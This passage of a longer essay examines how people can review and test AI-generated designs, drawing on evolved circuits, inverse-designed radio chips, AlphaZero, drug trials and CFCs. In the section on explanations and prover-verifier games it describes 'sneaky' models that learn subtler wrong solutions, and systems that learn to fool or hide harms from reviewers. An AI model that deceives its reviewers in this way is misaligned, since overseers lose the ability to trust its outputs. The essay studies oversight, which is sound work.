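It isn't clear how much of OpenAI's collection anyone has checked. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals and Lean versions for about 42% of the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to turn out right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the collection, cautions that its labels for Lean coverage don't imply that the files compile (that Lean accepts them).

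Only three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but that rate depends on how much people have read as well as how good the manuscripts are. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checker that examined eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions survived revision. A city that counted only the designs it had recalled could underestimate its harm rate in the same way.

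OpenAI has also tried holding back a result. In late October it announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, but kept the 1,147 pages private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with the proof and wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. This is close to Hubinger's case of a few important decisions, but the newspaper criticised the secrecy because outsiders couldn't look for errors.

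Early release makes more sense for proofs than for most physical designs. When a wrong proof is published, other people can find the mistake, usually before it hurts anyone. When an unsafe sealant goes into water pipes, people find the mistake by getting ill. The mathematicians were checking for correctness rather than harm, and OpenAI's model is not human-blind, since it works from instructions in English. But their experience still shows how long it can take to check a large release, even when a computer can do part of the work.

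### Why reviewers miss rare harms

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of harmful designs when those designs are rare. The best-known evidence is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage at an airport. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely found anything gave up on each picture sooner.

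Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips, in which people who had got used to pressing "no" pressed it before they had taken in what they saw. When people could correct their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that with harder pictures, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of mammograms into the normal work of a clinic, where cancer is rare, and also had radiologists read them in a session where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session.

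Judging a design from a list of physical effects is different from searching a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. But a reviewer who has approved 99 harmless brackets could easily stop reading the list for the hundredth too early. If the percentages did carry over, lowering the harm rate would still be worthwhile. If half the designs were harmful and reviewers missed 7% of those, they would miss harm in 3.5% of all the designs they reviewed. If 1% were harmful and reviewers missed 30% of those, they would miss harm in 0.3%, so a fiftyfold drop in the harm rate would reduce missed harms only about twelvefold.

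One remedy is to show reviewers harmful examples more often. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people were better at finding rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and feedback on each answer. Airports use software that similarly adds fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The city could likewise mix designs it knows are harmful with the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch.

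Planted designs take up reviewers' time, so their value depends on what the city does with the designs that nobody reads. Suppose 1% of real designs are harmful, half of the 60 designs that reviewers read each day are plants, and this planting lowers the miss rate from 30% to 7%. If the city holds back unread designs, the harmful designs that reviewers miss would fall from 0.3% of the real designs reviewed to 0.07%, although reviewers would read only half as many real designs. If the city releases unread designs, planting would let more harmful ones through, because 30 more real designs would go out unread each day and reviewers would catch about 0.28 harmful designs a day instead of 0.42.

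Short practice sessions would take fewer hours than constantly planting harmful examples among the outputs. Either way, somebody has to come up with the examples. Reviewers who practise on noisy trains and toxic sealants may get better at finding those but could still miss a harm that nobody thought to include.

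## Outputs that reviewers cannot understand

More hours and better practice help a reviewer only if she could recognise the harm by reading the design. She could read every line of some designs, get an answer to every question she asked, and still not know what they would do to people. An *opaque output* is one whose workings or effects a competent reviewer cannot determine by reading it. The definition specifies a competent reviewer because a nurse, for example, can understand almost no circuit diagrams, and a city can fix that by hiring an engineer.

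### Size, unfamiliar workings and unknown effects

Some designs are too big for a reviewer to understand. Every line of a railway signalling program may be simple, but the reviewer may not be able to keep enough of it in mind to notice that two distant parts conflict. A program with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts. At one minute per pair and six hours each weekday, checking every pair would take more than five years.

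Other designs are small but work in a way that nobody recognises. An engineer usually reads a circuit by spotting familiar pieces, such as an amplifier or a filter, and working out what they do together. If it has none, she can follow every wire and still not know what any of it is for, and hiring more engineers like her won't help.

A design can also be small and familiar but have effects that depend on facts nobody knows. A chemist can know the complete structure of a compound for train wheels without knowing what it does to someone who breathes the dust for twenty years. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Studies didn't link it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children, until around 1980.

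| Why the output is opaque | Example | What would make it less opaque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | A signalling program with 1,000 interacting parts | More hours, or a structure that lets reviewers judge the parts separately |
| Unfamiliar workings | A circuit with no recognisable pieces | Someone who studies the design and teaches others how it works |
| Unknown effects | A new compound that people will breathe for years | New facts, from experiments or long use |

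People can benefit from something without knowing how it works, as they did with aspirin. A reviewer looking for harm needs to know what a design does to people. Understanding how it works matters mainly because it helps her predict what the design will do in untested situations. Automatic checks don't fully replace that understanding. For example, sequence screening has missed some proteins redesigned by AI.

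### A circuit that used unconnected parts

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the classic example of unfamiliar workings, a circuit that a computer search designed without any information about what circuits normally look like. The search could use 100 cells in a tiny corner of a reconfigurable chip, and each cell could perform a simple logic operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting five volts for one and zero volts for the other.

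Telling the tones apart is hard because each cell responds in less than five nanoseconds, and one cycle of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Thompson gave the circuit no clock for timing the tones, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson used a *genetic algorithm*, which improves designs by repeated selection and random change. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying one circuit. A computer loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between them. The algorithm kept the best string and formed the other 49 by combining and altering high-scoring ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

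A search like this has about as little information about people as a design system can have, because its only input from the outside world is a voltage.

Working out what the search had produced took much more human attention. Thompson first traced the wires and found that only about half of the circuit had any path to the output. He then had a program hold cells constant one at a time, leaving each one fixed if the circuit still worked. This showed that 32 cells mattered, including some with no connected path to the output. When Thompson fixed the result of one such cell, the circuit performed much worse, even though no other cell received that result.

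He suggested that these cells affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields, but he didn't establish which. A reviewer who had only the diagram would sensibly have ignored them. The diagram was accurate and short enough to read, since 1,800 bits is about two sentences of English text.

Reviewers could still measure much of the circuit's behavior. Thompson tried other tones and found the output stayed at five volts above about 4.5 kHz and at zero below about 1.6 kHz. He also warmed the chip with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At 43 °C, the output for the higher tone occasionally dropped to zero, and at 23.5 °C, the output for the lower tone occasionally jumped to five volts. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

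But a reviewer who measures behaviour still has to work out which conditions to test. Suppose a city used this circuit at a level crossing to distinguish an "all clear" tone from a "train coming" tone. An engineer would probably think to test it on a hot day. If she didn't suspect that some cells might act through the power supply, she would have less reason to test it while a nearby motor was drawing on that supply.

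Checking the parts separately can also mislead a reviewer. Some cells in one corner of Thompson's circuit had so little influence that his program detected no change when it held any one of them constant. But by the time it was holding all of them constant, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope himself for several minutes at a time, looking for rare errors.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* explains that searches that test circuits in the real world produce this kind of surprise because the circuits can use regular features of their surroundings that no experimenter specified. A reviewer would not find those features in the specification. Few people have had to review such circuits so far, since evolved hardware apparently hasn't found mainstream use (Elektor, *Circuit Shorts*).

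### Radio chips with random-looking layouts

A related method is much closer to industrial use. Engineers usually design the metal structures on a radio chip by choosing a known layout and adjusting it. *Inverse design* starts from the required behaviour and searches for a layout that produces it. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes deep-learning models that do this in minutes for very high-frequency structures and complete broadband circuits.

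The AI-designed chip layouts look random. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

These chips are less mysterious than Thompson's circuit because engineers know the equations that govern them. A computer can calculate how any layout will behave, although *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), a Princeton thesis on the same kind of design, describes full simulation as resource-intensive and very slow. Engineers can also build the chip and measure its *scattering parameters*, which describe how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at each of the others. In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, the designer specifies these parameters and the method finds a structure to match.

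Engineers can find out what the chip does at its connections, but they can't easily say why this layout does it or which part is responsible for what. In a conventional filter, an engineer can point to the strip of metal that blocks an unwanted frequency and predict what shortening it would do. If the layout looks random, she has to run the simulation again for every change.

Sengupta also said that people are still essential because the AI sometimes produces flawed layouts, according to Electronics For You's *AI-driven design of advanced wireless chips*. Simulation and measurement should reveal a chip that doesn't meet its specification, but the specification may not cover harms to people. For example, a chip could meet every requirement at its connections and still leak a signal at a frequency that a hospital's heart monitors use. Engineers know to measure radio interference because they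 have encountered it before, but they have no such routine for a harm that nobody has seen.

Later work extends the method to more of the chip. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* uses AI to design both the arrangement of the circuit and its metal structures, and notes that the two strongly affect each other, which makes them harder for reviewers to judge separately. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes how researchers elsewhere used inverse design for a microwave power splitter, without starting from a fixed layout. In August 2025, Princeton University (2025) announced that it would lead a US effort to design better wireless chips, and again described the AI-assisted layouts as defying intuition. If the method eventually produces whole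 chips, a goal Sengupta has named, reviewers will face designs that are both unfamiliar and large.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn how an unfamiliar design works. The best evidence of this from a system that barely models people comes from AlphaZero, which taught itself chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for chess concepts that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

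AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. At each step, its network represents the position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones and looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

at every step they compared. They chose the v with the smallest total size, which makes most of its entries zero. Each v is then a compact description of something that the preferred continuation has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

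This produces many candidates, and most are useless to a person. To find the teachable ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Keeping only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games removed 27.1% of the remainder. At those rates, about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survive.

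The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
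| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated to that same square. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king just enough that White can later give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for pieces worth six. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose the game.

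The gains are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. If study had no effect and puzzles were equally likely to go better or worse the second time, at least eight of ten changes would still be improvements about 5% of the time. No grandmaster studied unrelated puzzles for comparison. Schut and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and acknowledged that the second set of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves.

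A solution also counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. A reviewer has to do more than match moves, because she must know when an idea fails as well as when it works. The researchers described some of the concepts themselves and warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. One grandmaster called the positions "very complicated". Even after studying AlphaZero's answers, the four grandmasters missed more than half of the new puzzles.

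AlphaZero needed no information about the grandmasters for any of this. The researchers compared its games with human games, chose the puzzles and relied on the grandmasters to work out the ideas from examples. The researchers didn't use the grandmasters' answers to train AlphaZero, so it gained no information about them. Covering 13 concepts in a game with fixed rules took a research project and the time of four of the best players in the world. A city with a thousand designs a day could do this for very few of them.

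### A good explanation depends on the reader

Review would take much less work if the system explained its own designs. But a good explanation depends on who will read it. An acoustics engineer may need only to read that the noise reaches 70 decibels at the hospital wall. A nurse may understand the problem sooner if the explanation compares the noise to an alarm on the ward. To choose between these explanations, the system needs information about what each reader already knows and is likely to overlook. That information is a human model, and it is exactly what the system would need to hide the noise from that reader.

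Developers who reward a system for being understood therefore push it towards modelling its readers, even if nobody gives it any facts about psychology. If they measure understanding by asking reviewers whether an explanation was clear, the system can learn what makes people feel that they have understood. A quiz about the design is a better measure, but the system can still learn which questions reviewers ask.

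Kirchner, Chen and colleagues examined this kind of training in language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They called a solution legible if a reader could tell whether it was correct, even without knowing how the model found it. They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

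The researchers then tried rewarding the model for solutions that a much smaller model could check. They wanted the checker to have *completeness*, which means accepting a helpful model's correct solutions, and *soundness*, which means rejecting every wrong solution, even from a model trying to fool it. A human reviewer with perfect soundness would have a miss rate of zero.

The small model first learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The large model was then randomly assigned either a helpful role, which rewarded convincing correct solutions most, or a "sneaky" role, which rewarded convincing wrong ones most. The small model then trained on a mixture that included the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

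Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge, even though no person took part in the training. By the end, they were as legible as the model's original solutions and correct much more often. They were still less accurate than those from the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

Mistakes in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, though this comes from a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed. The helpful and sneaky models were one network given different instructions, which fits Kumar and Garrabrant's view that informing people is very close to manipulating them.

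The small model that served as the reader became harder to fool with each round when it was about a thousandth the size of the large model, but not when the two were the same size. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a model can more easily simulate the mistakes of a reader that resembles it, although they couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause. If they are right, a system that can't predict a reader's mistakes is less able to fool that reader, even when it explains itself.

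These models belonged to the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, and they had learned from human text, so they were not examples of AI that does not model people. In Wen and colleagues' experiment from the same year, which had no sneaky role or answer key, training on human approval alone led people to accept more wrong answers. Later language models also model their users, which helps them both explain and mislead.

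The conflict between keeping a system blind to people and having it explain its outputs is a matter of degree. Short steps, consistent symbols and defined terms help almost every reader, and a system can use them without knowing much about anyone. The danger grows as an explanation fits a particular reviewer more closely. A record of which explanations she accepted gives the system far more information about her than a rule that every symbol must be defined.

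### Design rules

The simplest way to get readable designs from a blind system is to forbid unreadable ones. According to Thompson, human designers divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and then repeat this at higher levels. Designers could impose the same rules on a search. In a 10-by-10 grid of cells where only direct neighbours can interact, a reviewer has 180 pairs to consider. If any cell can affect any other, she has 4,950 pairs to consider, as well as combinations of three or more cells.

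People write such rules once and don't change them in response to what a reviewer approves, so the system learns little from them about the reviewer's mistakes. But a rule about the diagram may not constrain the physical object. Thompson's cells were already wired only to their neighbours, yet some apparently interacted without wires. Engineers normally prevent this with further restrictions, such as a clock that makes the cells change state together.

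Those restrictions also exclude the designs that make a blind search attractive. Princeton's engineers let a computer choose the layout because familiar ones had become a limitation. Instead of such restrictions, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. That might produce a more dependable circuit, but nobody would understand how it worked.

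### Simpler designs

Developers could also deduct points for each part a design contains, which requires no information about people. This helps when a design is opaque because of its size, but it helps less when the design works in an unfamiliar way. Only 32 of the cells in Thompson's circuit mattered, and he still couldn't explain how some of them worked.

Whether a city should accept a legibility tax depends on how bad the possible harm is. Suppose an opaque brake part is worth 100 if it is harmless and a simpler one is worth 92. After review, the opaque part still has a 1% chance of hurting people and the simpler one a 0.1% chance. If the harm counts as a loss of 500, the opaque part has the higher expected value, at 94 against about 91. If it counts as a loss of 1,000, the simpler part does, at about 91 against 89. The city might reasonably accept a luggage bracket that nobody understands,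 provided it has passed physical trials.

### A separate explainer

A third possibility is to have a second system explain the first one's designs. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn a hard-to-read solution into a well-written proof. They thought this might remove much of the legibility tax, since the first model's solutions would no longer need to be readable. They also worried that training the first model to make its own reasoning look clear might teach it to hide its intentions.

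This arrangement is attractive for a blind system because it keeps knowledge of people in the explainer and out of the search for designs. That knowledge stays out only if developers never reward the design system when reviewers accept an explanation. Otherwise, the search will come to favour designs that the explainer can make sound harmless.

The explainer itself can mislead. A general language model could write a fluent account of Thompson's circuit that wrongly described the unconnected cells as leftovers, and a reviewer who couldn't read the circuit couldn't spot the mistake. She could test the account by asking the explainer to predict what happens when someone fixes those cells at constant values, which an engineer can check in minutes. An explainer that predicts well in many new cases is probably roughly right about how the circuit works, though it could still leave out an effect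 that nobody asked about.

Developers could also build an explainer that has almost no model of people, by having it explain designs to another machine. Schut and colleagues used an earlier AlphaZero as the student, and Kirchner and colleagues used a small language model. In both studies, material that a limited machine could learn from or check often helped people too. But five of the 13 chess concepts that the earlier AlphaZero had learned did not help the grandmasters improve. Kirchner and colleagues' small model had learned from human text, which may be why the material it could check was often clear to people. A student model trained only on data about bridges and brakes might learn from explanations that no engineer could follow.

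This kind of training also needs an answer key. A computer can mark grade-school mathematics, but people would have to label designs as harmful or harmless, and an explainer trained on their labels would no longer be nearly blind. The training is also limited because, as Kirchner and colleagues pointed out, people can't always put what they know into words. Most people recognise a friend's face at once but couldn't tell a stranger how to recognise it.

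Even an honest explainer can't supply facts that nobody has. It could explain the structure of a new pipe sealant to a chemist, show how each part makes it stick, and predict how it will break down in hot water. If no one has studied what the fragments do to the liver, the chemist will understand how the sealant works but still not know whether water from the pipe is safe to drink.

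## Testing an output when reading it is not enough

The chemist could learn more by testing the water. She could run hot water through a sealed pipe for a month, give it to rats, and examine their livers. Healthy livers would be evidence that the sealant is safe, even if she never worked out what the fragments do in the liver.

Testing suits a system that does not model people, because people can observe what its designs do without understanding them. Test results are also harder to influence than a reviewer's judgment. A well-written report might sway a reviewer, but it can't change whether a rat's liver is damaged in a toxicity test.

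However, the chemist still has to decide which organs to examine. If the fragments damage the kidneys and she examines only the livers, the sealant will pass. Developers can also weaken a test by using its results to choose designs. If they search thousands of compounds for one that passes a three-month test, they will find some that cause no damage and some that take four months to cause damage.

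### Four stages of testing

People usually test a risky product in stages, starting where a failure costs least.

| Stage | What it adds | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Results for thousands of designs before anyone makes one | Computing time | Any process the programmers left out |
| Laboratory test | Real materials, cells and animals | Months of work, and harm to animals | Harms that occur only in people or in ordinary use |
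| Small supervised release | Real users, with experts watching | Months or years, and some risk to volunteers | Rare harms and slow ones |
| Monitoring after release | Many more users over many years | People get hurt before anyone finds the problem | Harms that nobody connects to the product |

Simulation can now replace some laboratory work. *From animal models to new approach methodologies* describes an AI tool that predicts the results of nine standard animal tests, such as tests for eye irritation. Its predictions match the animal results over 80% of the time, which is more often than repeated animal tests match each other. But even a program that predicted animal results perfectly would be wrong about people wherever animals react differently.

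Several imperfect stages can make a good filter if they miss different things. Suppose simulation, laboratory tests and a small release each catch 70% of the harmful compounds that reach them. Then only 2.7% of the harmful compounds get through all three. But if one harmful compound in ten does a kind of damage that no stage measures, more than 12% get through. Reducing that share below 10% requires a test that measures the missing kind of damage, however accurate the existing stages become.

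### A drug that AI designed

Medicine has the best records of this process, and it now has a case in which AI did much of the design. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein the drug should block and to generate the drug molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took roughly 18 months to go from choosing the protein to naming a candidate drug. The researchers tested the drug in animals and then in 78 healthy people in a phase I trial.

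The next step was a phase 2a trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the number of adverse events, which are medical problems that arise during treatment, whatever their cause.

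| Group | Patients | Share with any adverse event | Patients with a serious one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The groups are too small to show whether the drug caused the serious events at the highest dose, though those events look worrying. If the drug had no effect on serious events, there would still be about a 16% chance that at least seven of the ten affected patients in these two groups were taking it.

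Other accounts are more reassuring. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a statement from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, reports no serious safety issues. It lists diarrhoea and abnormal liver function as the most common problems, each in 14.8% of patients, and says all adverse events resolved when patients stopped the drug. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports no *treatment-related* serious events at the highest dose.

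These accounts may be consistent with AJMC's numbers. People with a fatal lung disease often have serious medical problems, so doctors record every problem and then judge separately whether the drug caused it. Comparison with the placebo group in a large trial can show whether the drug causes such problems, even if nobody understands how it works. With 17 patients on placebo, much more depends on the doctors' judgement, and they have less information to base it on when the drug works in an unfamiliar way.

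The trial was also too small to reveal rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in a hundred, there is a 58% chance that none of the 54 people on the drug would have it. Twelve weeks is a short time to take a drug for a chronic disease. The researchers called for longer trials with more patients.

The researchers also asked patients about their quality of life, but the answers varied so much that they called these data "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC. A reviewer looking for harms that people feel, such as poor sleep, may need a larger trial than a reviewer looking for damage that shows up in a blood test.

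A larger trial has begun. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the trial involves 47 centres in China and will mainly measure how quickly patients lose lung capacity. If half the patients take the drug, a side effect that occurs in one in a hundred people would probably appear, but one that occurs in one in a thousand would have an 85% chance of affecting nobody in the trial.

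Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient received a dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expected three to four years between the start of phase III and approval, if all goes well. By contrast, Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* puts the company's average time from starting a project to choosing a candidate drug at 13 months. Faster computers might shorten that further, but they can't shorten the time it takes for side effects to appear in patients.

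*Redefining drug discovery* cites an analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-designed molecules succeeded in phase I by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, so this suggests that developers can screen out many obvious harms beforehand. Only about 40% of an even smaller set succeeded in phase II. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes REC-994, which showed limited effectiveness in trials. Relatively few patients had taken it by then, and limiting that number is the main benefit of testing in stages.

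### What happened to 222 drugs after approval

Trials miss some harms even when everyone follows the rules. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a study that followed all 222 new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event after approval.

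The researchers counted three kinds of event.

| Safety event | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The drug left the market because of safety concerns | 3 |
| The FDA added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, or expanded an existing one | 61 |
| The FDA issued a public safety communication | 59 |

Some drugs had several events, so there were more events than affected drugs. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) gives a median of 4.2 years from approval to a drug's first event.

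The delay isn't surprising, given how regulators test drugs. The Hospitalist reports that most trials supporting FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of producing no cases. Once a million people take the drug, about a hundred will have liver failure, and doctors may notice a pattern.

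Some harms take much longer to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. In that study, a drug had an estimated 20% chance of acquiring a new boxed warning or leaving the market over 25 years.

Regulators can approve drugs sooner by accepting fewer and shorter trials, but this leaves more problems to be found by monitoring after approval. In Downing and colleagues' study, drugs with accelerated approval had more safety events. So did drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. Rushed reviewers may have missed problems, though difficult drugs may also take longer to review and carry more risk.

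### Why 32% is not a miss rate

Downing and colleagues found that about a third of approved drugs later had a safety event. This differs from the FDA's miss rate, which is the share of all harmful drugs that its reviewers fail to stop. To calculate the miss rate, we would also need to know how many harmful drugs the FDA had stopped.

If all 71 drugs were harmful and no other approved drug was, the reviewers' miss rate would depend on how many harmful drugs they had rejected. It would be 50% if they had rejected another 71, and 10% if they had rejected 639. The 32% would be the same in both cases.

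Not all 71 approvals were mistakes. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. A cancer drug that saves many lives and occasionally damages the heart may warrant both approval and a warning. The reviewers might have approved it even if they had known about the heart damage from the start.

Some drugs without a safety event may still be hurting people in ways nobody has connected to the drug. Downing told Brennan that the analysis couldn't show whether people were finding the "right number" of safety events.

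The rate also depends heavily on what researchers count. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs. Of these, 69.2% had later safety actions, but those included additions to the ordinary warnings on the label. Only 11.5% got a new boxed warning, and only 3.8% left the market for safety reasons.

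Closer monitoring may also reveal more harm. The FDA required safety analyses in the follow-up studies for 13 drugs given accelerated approval, and 12 of them later had a safety action, compared with 24 of 39 other drugs. Mooghali and colleagues suggested that active monitoring may help people detect harm, but the FDA may have required the analyses for drugs it already suspected of having a problem.

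### Chlorofluorocarbons

Drug testing works as well as it does partly because doctors know that a drug's harms will show up in the people who take it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by contrast, did their damage where nobody was checking for it. Chemists first made them in 1928 as coolants for refrigerators. Earlier coolants could burn or poison people. CFCs passed the tests that people thought to run, since they didn't catch fire and were safe to breathe in ordinary use.

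Manufacturers soon found other uses for CFCs, including spray cans and air conditioners. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts sales of CFC spray cans at 2.3 billion a year by 1968. In *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (2006), the chemist F. Sherwood Rowland explains how he and Mario Molina came to suspect a problem. In 1972, Rowland learned that James Lovelock had detected a CFC in the air far from any factory. Lovelock had found it in every sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica, at levels suggesting that the atmosphere held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made.

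Rowland and Molina set out to find what eventually happens to these molecules. Sunlight near the ground doesn't break them up, rain doesn't wash them out, and they don't react with oxygen. They therefore drift around for decades until some reach an altitude of about 30 kilometres. There, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom, which destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

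ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again. It destroys about a thousand ozone molecules before it reacts with methane, and a further reaction can then release it. Ozone protects people from ultraviolet light that can damage their skin and eyes. In 1974, Rowland and Molina proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. They calculated that if emissions continued at the 1972 level, the ozone layer would eventually lose at least 10% of its ozone.

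CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen and dangerous in the upper atmosphere. A chemist looking for a safe coolant would count low reactivity as a strength. A design system scored on boiling point, fire risk and toxicity might well propose the same compounds, and its reviewers would probably welcome them.

More expertise wouldn't have helped much either. At a conference in 1969, a leading ozone researcher listed 17 chemical reactions and called them the only important ones in the stratosphere, the layer that contains most ozone. None involved chlorine. A simulation based on that list would have shown no harm from CFCs. A small trial would also have shown no harm, because the CFCs from a few thousand refrigerators would have had no detectable effect on the ozone layer.

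Monitoring was also slow to help. Scientists had measured ozone since the 1920s, but their instruments couldn't detect damage that hadn't happened yet, and most CFC molecules take decades to break down. Scientists discovered the harm when they did because Lovelock had built an extremely sensitive detector and two chemists wondered where the CFCs went.

CFC use grew by about 10% a year from 1950 to 1975, doubling roughly every seven years. At that rate, a seven-year delay in finding a problem about doubles the total amount already made. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987) records an international convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and an agreement to control CFC emissions in 1987. The agreement, which was revised in 1992 to ban further manufacture, greatly reduced emissions. But the molecules last so long that Rowland expected the ozone layer to take the rest of this century to recover.

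### When testing works

A test exposes a limited number of people or places to a product for a limited time, while someone measures a limited number of things. It can therefore reveal a harm only if the harm appears soon, at small scale and in something that someone measures. Roughly,

P(test reveals the harm) = P(soon) × P(at small scale) × P(measured)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the city tries its pipe sealant in one apartment building for a year. There is a 60% chance that any harm would appear within the year, a 90% chance that one building would then be enough to show it, and a 50% chance that the doctors would be measuring the right thing. The trial has only a 27% chance of revealing the harm, even though no single figure looks disastrous.

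Testing also needs the harm to be reversible. A trial can reveal the harm either way, but the residents need to be able to recover once the city replaces the pipe. If the sealant has permanently damaged their livers, the trial's results can still protect other people, but the city can't undo the harm to the residents.

CFCs failed all four conditions, but most products meet some of them.

| Output | Harm appears soon | At small scale | In something measured | Can people reverse it? |
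| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | Often | Yes, if the harm is common | Often | Often, by stopping the drug |
| Radio chip | Usually | Usually | If someone thinks to test for it | Usually, by replacing the chip |
| Self-copying organism | Unclear | Only in a sealed laboratory | Hard to know what to measure | Probably not after release |
| One-time plan | Often not | Only for parts of the plan | Partly | Often not |

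A drug can be tested fairly well because its effects mostly stay with the person who takes it. How long the trial must last depends on who takes the drug. The patients rentosertib is meant for survive only three or four years after diagnosis on average, so a harm that takes twenty years to develop matters much less to them than it would to children drinking from a sealed pipe.

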